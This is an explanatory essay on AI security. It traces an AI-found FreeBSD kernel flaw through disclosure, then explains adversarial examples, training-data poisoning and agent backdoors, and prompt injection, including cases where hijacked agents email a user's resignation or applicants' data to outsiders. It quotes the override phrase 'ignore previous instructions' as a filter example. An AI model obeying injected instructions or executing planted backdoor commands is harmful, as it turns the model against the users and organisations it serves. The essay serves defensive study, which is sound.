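# AI security expertise and AI-driven vulnerability discovery

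## Software flaws, trained models and security assurance

AI security is the work of protecting computer systems that contain artificial intelligence from people who try to break into them, steal from them or misuse them. It combines computer security with machine learning, the branch of computing behind current AI, and few people know both fields well. Computer security deals mostly with mistakes in programs, which a person can find in the code and correct, whereas machine learning produces systems whose behaviour comes from training on examples and can't be read line by line.

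The fields also overlap because AI systems have become good at finding mistakes in ordinary software. The remaining questions are what a security specialist has to learn to assess an AI system, and what changes in security work when an AI system does the searching.

A vulnerability is any weakness that lets someone break a system's security. It can be a code flaw or a model weakness. A code flaw is a mistake in a program's code, design or configuration that an attacker can use. A model weakness is a way to make a trained model misbehave because of what it learned, rather than because of a faulty line of code. Code flaws are older and better understood than model weaknesses.

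### The life of a code flaw

Programs keep data in buffers, stretches of memory with a set size. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of common programming mistakes, gives a small example in which a program reserves room for three identification numbers and then stores four. The program writes the fourth number into memory that belongs to something else. C, the language of much operating-system code, does not prevent this. Often the program just crashes, but the neighbouring memory may hold a return address, which records where the computer should continue once the current piece of code finishes. An attacker who can overwrite that address can make the computer run instructions they choose.

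A mistake of this sort entered FreeBSD, a free operating system for servers and other machines, on 3 November 2008. *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the public record of the case from the AI company Anthropic, describes a flaw in the code that checks signatures on network requests for shared files. The code first copied part of each request into a 128-byte buffer. Other fields already filled 32 of those bytes, leaving 96, but the surrounding code accepted up to 400. A sender could therefore write 304 bytes past the end of the buffer. The copying came before the signature check, so the sender did not need a valid signature.

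For more than 17 years the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it (the term also covers one that has no fix yet). In March 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found it with the help of Claude, the company's language model. His report to FreeBSD included working exploits, which are methods or programs that use a vulnerability to cause a breach. These gave an outsider full control of a test machine. Carlini told the software's maintainers that a language model had found the bug but that he had checked it personally. He also admitted some unease, because an overflow so old and so easy to reach felt like something that somebody should have caught already.

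Carlini wrote to the maintainers privately, a practice called coordinated disclosure, so that a fix could be ready before the vulnerability became public. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, published by CERT/CC, which has handled such reports since 1988, explains that publicity can help attackers if the people running the software have no remedy yet. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the steps in order as discovery, reporting, validation, prioritisation, repair, public notice and deployment, when the owners of the affected machines install the fix.

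Triage consists of validation and prioritisation, which means establishing whether a reported vulnerability is real, how serious it is and what to fix first. In this case, it matters a great deal whether an attacker must log in first. FreeBSD (2026) contradicts itself on this point in its security advisory, answering no in the description of the problem and yes in the paragraph on impact. In *rpcsec_gss*, the note that accompanies the patch, the developer markj (2026) refers to an "unauthenticated user", which agrees with Carlini's report.

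Carlini had suggested a bigger buffer, but markj instead wrote a short patch that checks that the copy will fit. The maintainers acknowledged the report on 19 March, the day it arrived, markj wrote the patch on 24 March, and FreeBSD published it with the advisory on 26 March. The flaw also received a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-4747*, lists the affected versions, credits the finder and links to the advisory, so administrators can check whether their machines are at risk.

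A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. FreeBSD offered no workaround for systems that need the affected module, so administrators had to upgrade and restart. They had little time, because anyone can find the flaw by reading the published patch. In *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026), the security firm Calif describes asking Claude for an exploit on the morning of 29 March, three days after the advisory. The firm had a working exploit by late afternoon, though the person in charge had been away from the keyboard for much of the day.

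Buffer overflows still rank among the most dangerous software weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) puts out-of-bounds writes fifth and lists three narrower types of buffer overflow further down. In the *Secure by Design Alert*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the FBI call them "unforgivable" defects because the ways to prevent them are well known. The most thorough is to write software in a memory-safe language, which has built-in checks that stop a program from writing outside its buffers. CISA concedes that rewriting existing code takes a lot of effort and recommends switching in stages, starting with new code. Old C code will remain in use for a long time, and people will keep searching it for mistakes.

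### How testers look for flaws

The usual methods for that search are older than current AI systems. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes most of them and their limits.

In code review, someone other than the programmer reads the code with particular questions in mind, such as whether it checks the size of data before copying it. This is slow, so Black and colleagues suggest reserving it for small pieces of code, typically under 100 lines, that carry significant risk.

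Static analysis examines code without running it, usually with an automatic scanner that looks for suspicious patterns. A scanner can go through a very large program every night, but it raises false alarms and usually cannot determine whether a suspicious line is a real vulnerability or whether another part of the program makes it harmless. Scanners also do poorly on logic errors, such as a missing check on who may see which file.

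Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of malformed or random inputs until something breaks. A crash is strong evidence of a fault, so fuzzing yields few false alarms, and the input that caused the crash helps the developer find the fault. However, fuzzing has difficulty reaching code deep inside a program. Black and colleagues give the example of a date field, where the program rejects nearly all random text and even plausible dates may never reach the code that handles leap centuries. Modern fuzzers partly overcome this by tracking which parts of the program each input has reached and then directing new inputs towards the rest.

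In a penetration test, skilled people are authorised to try to break into a working system "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts it on its page *CHECK penetration testing*. Without permission, the test would be a crime. Under the British government's guidance page *Penetration testing*, public bodies agree beforehand when the test will happen, whether it should target staff as well as machines, and whether outside suppliers consent to an attack on their systems. People who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses are also called a red team, a term that AI companies have adopted for their own tests.

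The FreeBSD flaw lasted 17 years even though it was a missing size check, which code review, scanners and fuzzers are all meant to catch. One reason is that nobody can try every input to any but the tiniest programs, and Black and colleagues warn that even a set of tests that runs nearly all of the code "guarantees little". Somebody has to choose where to look, and that choice depends on expertise and hours of attention. AI agents that search for flaws matter to security mainly because they change how much of both is available.

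### How a model is made

To sort letters from invoices, a programmer can write rules, while a machine-learning engineer collects thousands of letters and invoices and uses a training procedure to produce a model that tells them apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes this procedure, deep learning, roughly as follows.

The model is a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, combines them and passes on a result. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. At the start of training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is useless. The training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of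 times. In a network trained on pictures, the early layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and the later ones to combinations of these, such as faces. Nobody programs the network to look for edges, but it learns to do so because this reduces the error.

Language models go through the same process with text. Developers gather a very large collection of writing and train the model to predict how each passage continues, which is the expensive part. A second round, post-training, uses smaller and more carefully chosen material to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. The result is a large file of numbers, the model's weights. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organisations with an AI product rent access to a model or download its weights instead of training their own. Their security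 assessors often have no access to the training data.

The weights normally stay fixed while a model is in use. The model receives a prompt, which is a single run of text, and produces a continuation. The prompt may contain the product developer's standing instructions, the user's question and a few pages from a document, one after another. Several attacks on language models exploit the fact that a prompt presents instructions and data alike as text, whereas an ordinary program keeps them separate.

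An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a code editor, a browser or a command line. The model writes out a request, for example to open a certain file. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. The harness also supplies the tools, divides up the work and checks results. An agent can make a damaging mistake, such as deleting a file, before a person has the chance to notice it, as they might notice a bad answer from a chatbot.

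### Which parts are code and which are learned

One fairly typical product is an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents and can send email for them. Programmers wrote most of it.

| Part of the product | Where it comes from | Example of a fault | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page, login, document store | Programmers write it | One employee can open another's files | Correct the code |
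| Server program that runs the model | Programmers write it | An oversized request overflows a buffer | Install a patch |
| Harness and tool permissions | Programmers write it, administrators configure it | The email tool accepts any address | Narrow the permission |
| Standing instructions | Staff write them in plain language | The model does not always follow them | Reword and test again |
| Weights | Training produces them | A slightly altered input gets a wrong answer | Retrain, or add checks around the model |

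A security specialist can apply the methods described above to the web page, the server program and the harness. The weights, however, contain no statements that a reviewer could point to, such as one that copies data without checking its size, and no pattern for a scanner to match. A fuzzer can still send inputs, but a model that reveals a secret does not crash, so the tester needs another way to recognise failure. Anyone can read the standing instructions, but their effect depends on the weights.

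Flaws in trained models are also repaired differently from flaws in ordinary software. FreeBSD could fix its flaw by adding one check and be fairly confident that the check works, but retraining a model changes many behaviours at once. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

The people who maintain security's reference works have recognised the gap. Black and colleagues list machine-learning code among the kinds of software that need specialised testing beyond the minimum they set out, but they do not cover that testing. Five years later, MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) announced separate life-cycle phases for AI in the CWE catalogue of programming mistakes, because AI development does not always fit the stages of traditional software. Maintainers can now record that a weakness arose during an AI-specific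 stage of development, but the new phases do not supply the specialised tests.

### Assurance

Owners of a system usually want to know whether it is safe enough to use, and a list of flaws, however long, does not tell them. Assurance is the work of answering that question by gathering and judging evidence that the system meets stated security claims. The claims must be stated because, as Black and colleagues point out, testers always need a reference to test against, such as a specification or a security policy. "The server is secure" is too vague to test, but a tester can try to break the claim that "nobody without an account can read files on this server", and a competent tester's failure to break it counts as evidence for it. Other evidence can come from the programmers' training, the way they work and the record of failures in daily use.

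Internal teams do most of this work, though this means judging their own or their colleagues' work. Black and colleagues want them to begin as early as possible in development, when they know the code best. Outside testers are more independent and often have more practice at attacking systems. The NCSC's CHECK scheme approves companies to do penetration tests for British government departments and critical infrastructure. Auditors focus more on whether the organisation has and follows sound procedures for finding and fixing vulnerabilities than on the system itself.

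These jobs overlap. The NCSC recommends penetration testing as a way to find vulnerabilities before an attacker does. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a glossary entry for software testers, treats it more like a financial audit, in which an outside group occasionally checks whether the methods the finance team uses every day are good enough. On that view, an organisation that relies on a yearly test to discover its flaws is misusing the test. The audit comparison seems the better guide for large systems, because a few testers can cover only a small part of one in a week or two.

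The evidence is harder to judge for an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risks in the real world. Suppose the company with the document assistant claims that the assistant will never email confidential files to outsiders. If the harness blocks every outside address, a conventional tester can check the claim by examining the code and trying to get round the block. If the harness allows outside addresses and the company relies on the model to refuse, the claim depends on the model's weights, and the tester has to know how models fail.

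## How attacks on trained models differ from attacks on code

An attacker can make a model fail without finding a bug in anyone's code. It may be enough to alter the input slightly, plant text in the training data, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read. A defence against one of these attacks often does nothing against the others, so each needs a separate explanation.

### Adversarial examples

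An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. In image recognition the alteration can be too small for a person to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to compute one, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, y is the right answer, and θ is the model's weights. J is the error that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the error changes as the pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, and ε sets the size of the step. Adding η to x therefore changes every pixel by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the error. Training uses much the same calculation to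 reduce the error, but it changes the weights instead of the picture.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model accepts anything with a score above zero and rejects the rest. It has 1,000 inputs, every weight has a size of 0.05 (some positive, some negative), and one particular case scores 0.8. The attacker may change each input by no more than 0.02. They lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one, so each change takes 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 off the score. Over all the inputs this comes to

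0.02 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 1.0

and the score drops from 0.8 to −0.2. The model now rejects what it accepted before, though no single input has moved by more than 0.02. In general the score moves by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight, so the same tiny step does more damage when there are more inputs. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.03. A model can therefore cope well with noisy pictures and still fail on one that somebody has altered on purpose.

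Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, with a step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits, but one neural network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, was enough to change a network's answer for a photograph.

Researchers disagree about how far the linear account explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly near an input, and found that its response is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, list several rival explanations, including the shape of the boundary between classes and the model's reliance on patterns that predict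 the answer but are easy to disturb. The sum above is exact for a linear model but only a rough approximation for a deep one. The attack works on both. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that the problem is still open in computer vision after more than ten years.

Keeping a model's weights secret is a weak defence, even though the formula requires them. The same altered input often fools models with different designs and training data, so an attacker can compute it on their own model and then try it on someone else's.

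### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Bigger models train on more text, so this would make them harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned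 documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

Models of every size tested learned from 250 poisoned documents to write gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

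This result is narrow because the backdoor only made models produce gibberish, which is more of a nuisance than a security breach. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

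An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one route, public comments on web pages. To avoid posting on live sites, they simulated comments on pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers train on. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. The usual software for extracting text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. That would be laborious by hand but feasible for a program that posts comments automatically. They found that advertisements would not work because their text does not reach the archive.

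A backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive clean post-training, at least in small models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, post-trained them on clean data and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, and an innocent user might easily mention such a path. For 92.7% of requests that included one, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. It never did so on a separate set of ordinary requests.

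This took far more than 250 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, in a single training run with a trigger made of rare characters, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, again with 32 attempts at each. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents an attacker needs to cause a precise and harmful action.

It is unclear whether bigger models are safer. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents worked on 13.1% of requests in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they taught models to favour one company over a rival. After post-training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one roughly ten times larger kept less than 15%. The results may differ because a general preference is easier to train away than a fixed response to a trigger. Neither team tested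 models close in size to the leading commercial ones.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can even strengthen the attack, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In their simplest experiment, they put a white patch on 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training set also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the patch was put on those other digits, the trained network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%. Their explanation is that the poisoned pictures alone don't show whether the shape or the patch means "7", and the clean pictures rule out the shape, so the network learns to rely on the patch.

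The same pattern appeared in language models. In one case, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, but adding 100,000 clean examples produced a working backdoor. An auditor who trains a test model on only a suspicious batch of data could therefore see nothing wrong and approve a batch that creates a backdoor in the full mixture.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. Security staff who know websites tend to compare it with SQL injection, a code flaw that is nearly 30 years old. David C, technical director for platforms research at the NCSC, calls this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

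Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website lets customers look up their orders by surname, and a careless programmer has built the command by pasting in whatever the customer types. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database runs it, because the command and the fragment arrive as a single string of text. The attacker may then be able to read or change the whole database.

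The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database treats anything in the slot as a surname, even if it looks like a command. This removes the flaw completely wherever programmers use it, and SQL injection is now rare on websites. In a buffer overflow, an attacker also gets the machine to treat data as instructions, and engineers can again restore the separation between the two.

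A language model has no such slot, since instructions and documents reach it in the same prompt. The model splits the whole prompt into short pieces of text called tokens and predicts the next one. As David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training can make a model more likely to obey the developer than a sentence in a document, but this is a learned tendency, not a rule that software enforces. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, which helps somewhat, but the marks are also just part of the input the model uses to make its prediction.

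David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. If the model can also use tools, the damage can go beyond a bad recommendation. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an OpenAI test in which a browser agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

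David C would rather think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so its owner should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call. He suggests that if the owner can't accept the risk that remains after other precautions, the task may not suit a language model.

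### Copying a model or its training data

Some attacks extract information that a model's owner meant to keep private. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains a copy on them. This saves the attacker the cost of developing a model, and the copy's weights can be used to compute adversarial examples for the original. Models can also leak their training data, because they memorise some passages and may repeat them in response to certain prompts. Leaking medical records or private messages in this way is a breach of confidentiality, even though nobody has broken into a server. The attacker uses the product much as a customer would, so the owner may notice only an unusual number of questions.

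### Finding and demonstrating a weakness

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published two early accounts of what this means for security work. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) examined whether the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities fit machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) summarised a July 2022 workshop of specialists from industry, universities, law and government. The workshop took place before the release of ChatGPT, when most known attacks came from research labs and many targeted image or voice recognition. Many of the two reports' conclusions have held up, but not all.

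The first difference is where the problem is located. The FreeBSD flaw was in a few lines of code that a developer could correct. A model weakness comes from what Musser and colleagues describe as a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, and it is often hard to predict before training is complete. A tester who gets a document assistant to leak a file can show the prompt and the leaked text, but usually can't say which weights are responsible.

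With a trained model, it may be unclear whether there is a vulnerability at all. Musser and colleagues mention people who wear sunglasses so that a face-recognition system has more trouble identifying them. This could be an attack, or something the system's owner should expect. A program that writes past the end of its buffer is wrong whatever its purpose, but a model's wrong answer is a security failure only if somebody has decided what the model must never do. Testers therefore need the stated security claims that assurance depends on at an earlier stage, to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary mistake.

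Failures in trained models are also harder to reproduce. Anyone with an affected version of FreeBSD could confirm Carlini's report. Lohn and Hoffman point out that many models adapt to their user, as when a phone learns its owner's face, so an attack on one copy may not work on another. Musser and colleagues add that some organisations retrain their models constantly. Most language model products also pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and then fail. This is one reason Hu and colleagues gave their agents 32 attempts at each request. A useful report of a model weakness has to state the exact version of the model, the full prompt, the settings, the number of attempts and how many succeeded.

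Lohn and Hoffman concluded that security teams would need working exploits to check their own models, since an ordinary scan for outdated software versions would find nothing. They thought it fairly safe to circulate such exploits because attacks on machine learning were unreliable in practice. A pattern painted on a missile launcher, for example, has to fool the camera in every frame and from every angle. Their case for circulating exploits is much weaker now, because a hidden instruction in an email has to work only once, and the attacker can easily send another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition with 272,000 attempts, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Even an attack that fails 99 times in 100 can be useful to an attacker who automates the attempts.

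A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack on a trained model proves much less than it would for code. Testing can't show that a program has no flaws either, but a reviewer who finds a correct size check in the FreeBSD code can see that it will stop every oversized request, including those nobody has tried. A model's weights contain no comparable check to read. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in Hu and colleagues' experiment averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability after their first round of training, against 58.3% for a clean one, so someone who did not know the trigger could not have detected the poisoning from the scores. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tried 949 cases of prompt injection on agents that ran on GPT-5.5, and none succeeded. They warn against reading this as immunity, because their test used a fixed set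 of attacks, and attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every leading model in larger trials.

### Whether a model weakness can be repaired

In the CSET reports, Lohn and Hoffman expected fixes for model weaknesses to be slow and imperfect, and Musser and colleagues wrote that a repair may require expensive retraining or may not be feasible at all. People in the field often make the stronger claim that model weaknesses "cannot be patched". Whether that is true depends on what counts as a patch.

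Retraining a model only partly protects it from attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data, the model's error rate on such inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but it was still very confident in its wrong answers. Lohn and Hoffman cite the winning model in a competition to make image classifiers more robust. It needed additional training on more than a billion images, its accuracy on normal pictures dropped from 79% to 62%, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. They also report that OpenAI found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 and decided that it was not serious enough to justify retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

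Training a leading model from scratch has since become far more expensive, but developers can now make repairs by giving a finished model some extra training instead of starting again each time. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for new ways to hijack the company's browser agent, so that OpenAI can defend against them before criminals find them. According to eWeek, OpenAI trained an updated version directly against attacks like the resignation email. This looks much like patching, except that nobody can show that an attack is gone for good. OpenAI itself wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

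Training on more injection attacks can make agents easier to hijack, according to research covered in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of attacks may contain many copies of the same one. Extra training may also fail to remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues planted one that survived three rounds of clean post-training.

Filters inspect a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. The crudest kind blocks known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises against relying on this, because there are endless ways to say the same thing. A second language model can look for suspicious text more flexibly, and the attacker then has to fool both models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that this makes attacks harder, but not that it guarantees protection. Filters also flag harmless text by mistake. *Intent-Aware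 Protection for AI Agents* (2026) mentions a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, which researchers use to measure how often this happens. Many published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes both defensive prompts and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) as still vulnerable to such attackers.

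The remaining option is to accept that an attacker may fool the model and to limit the resulting damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do, or what the user gives up |
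|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can do nothing that is not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get a yes for their own document |
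| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model hands back |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as the choice of a database query |

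If an assistant has to send today's calendar to the user's boss, it can decide on its plan, including the boss's address, before reading the calendar. A malicious calendar entry then can't make it write to anyone else, but it can still change what the boss reads. Designs like this offer guarantees about the assistant's actions, which a tester can check by reading code, but not about the truth of what the model writes.

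The best evidence on how well this works comes from tests of CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich that combines two models with a generated program. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it in systems where one agent assigns tasks to others. On average across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it.

All the remaining successful attacks had the same cause. One agent correctly treated a piece of text as untrusted data and then included it in a request to a second agent, which took the whole request as an instruction from its user. In one demonstration, a line hidden in a database of job applicants passed through two agents without effect and then made a third email the applicants' details to an outsider. The system was insecure even though each agent was secure when considered alone. The researchers then gave the agents a separate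 channel for untrusted data, like the slot in a parameterised query, and no attack succeeded. With 949 cases per model, a true success rate of up to 0.4% is still compatible with that result.

Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On a set of business tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models the loss from CaMeL was 13.4 points, so it may shrink as models improve. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* also notes that the guarantees of such systems depend on rules people have written in advance about what the agent may do, and asks where those rules are supposed to come from. If the rules let an assistant email any customer, they do little to stop an attacker who can pose as one. The system could instead ask the user to confirm each sensitive step, but Beurer-Kellner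 and colleagues warn that tired people approve things they shouldn't.

On present evidence, it is therefore fair to say that a model's weights "cannot be patched", but the phrase is misleading when applied to the whole product. Limits on permissions can stop a hijacked agent. Hu and colleagues recommend them against backdoors too, because a poisoned agent must still run its command somewhere. Such limits do little for a classifier whose wrong answer is itself the harm. A camera that misreads a stop sign needs another safeguard, such as the independent sensors that Lohn and Hoffman suggest.

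### Who needs to know

Carlini told FreeBSD's maintainers about the flaw first, and the public heard about it once there was a patch. Lohn and Hoffman argued that this order makes less sense if the vendor can't fix the problem. The users are then the ones who bear the risk and can reduce it, for instance by turning off face recognition on a phone, so they should be told even if there is no patch. Lohn and Hoffman noted that the British government did not disclose vulnerabilities in software it considered "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing a single one would bring no benefit. The same reasoning applied to machine learning could leave users of many systems unaware of their flaws.

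Vendors matter more today than Lohn and Hoffman expected. A company that rents out access to its model can retrain it and replace it for all customers at once, without waiting for them to install a patch. That is a reason to tell the developer first, as in coordinated disclosure. He and Zharmagambetov did something similar after their competition. They gave each company the successful attacks on its own models and passed the full collection to the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI.

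The developer of a model is often only one of several parties who need to hear about an attack. Another company may have built the harness and chosen the tools, and a third may be running the product on its own documents. If the weights are published, people who have downloaded them need to know too. And since attacks on one model often work on others, telling only one developer may leave its competitors exposed. The organisation that runs the product has the least influence over the weights, but it can act fastest. If it learns that an email can hijack its assistant, it can switch off the email tool the same afternoon, without waiting for anyone to retrain the model.

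## What red teams and incidents show about deployed AI systems

Researchers developed most attacks on trained models in laboratories, often using models they had built themselves. Security specialists disagree about how much a company that runs an AI product should spend on guarding against these attacks. Some expect attackers to keep exploiting ordinary code flaws, while others think attackers can now get in more easily through language models.

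### The sceptical case

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about computer security, argued in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020) that hacking into a system can be far easier than fooling its model. Researchers had made a plastic turtle that an image classifier identified as a gun from every angle. Schneier pointed out that someone who hacked into the system could just swap the labels "turtle" and "gun", and the software would not detect the change. The swap would work even on a model that resisted every adversarial example. Similarly, a thief can copy a model's weights from a badly protected server instead of reconstructing them from thousands of the model's answers.

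Schneier compared attacks on AI systems with attacks on cryptography. Academics have broken ciphers that people once thought secure, but attackers mostly bypass the encryption because everything around it is weaker. Schneier expected most attacks on AI systems to bypass the machine learning too. But he also saw an advantage in attacking the model directly. The attacker uses the system more or less as intended, which is safer than breaking into a network and may be easier to repeat on many targets.

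*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines evidence of what attackers do. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved an adversarial example. A security company also gave them data from a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller set they examined by hand, attackers had used old tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

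This shows that simple tricks can trouble a modern detector, but it is weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else. The data covered only pages on which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed any that made the detector confidently wrong. Adversarial examples often have that effect, as the altered digits did in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

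"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" gives reasons why gradients would be of little use to attackers. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attackers who send large numbers of trial messages, and few messages reach the layer where deep learning matters most. The filter also delays its verdict, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused it. Academic research mostly ignored such layered systems. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning.

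The argument still holds for some systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) is about software that monitors networks for intruders. Outsiders can't see such a model's weights or send it test inputs, and they can't alter network traffic as freely as they can alter the pixels in an image. The paper repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence that an intruder has ever used gradients to avoid detection.

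### What language models changed

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues, bases its argument on attackers taking the easiest route to their goal. For a spam filter or an intrusion detector, that route rarely involves the mathematics of the model. For an assistant that reads email, it may consist of emailing a few sentences, which requires no gradients, no copy of the model and no account on the victim's system. Attackers still don't need to compute gradients, but that is no longer a reason to give model weaknesses a low priority.

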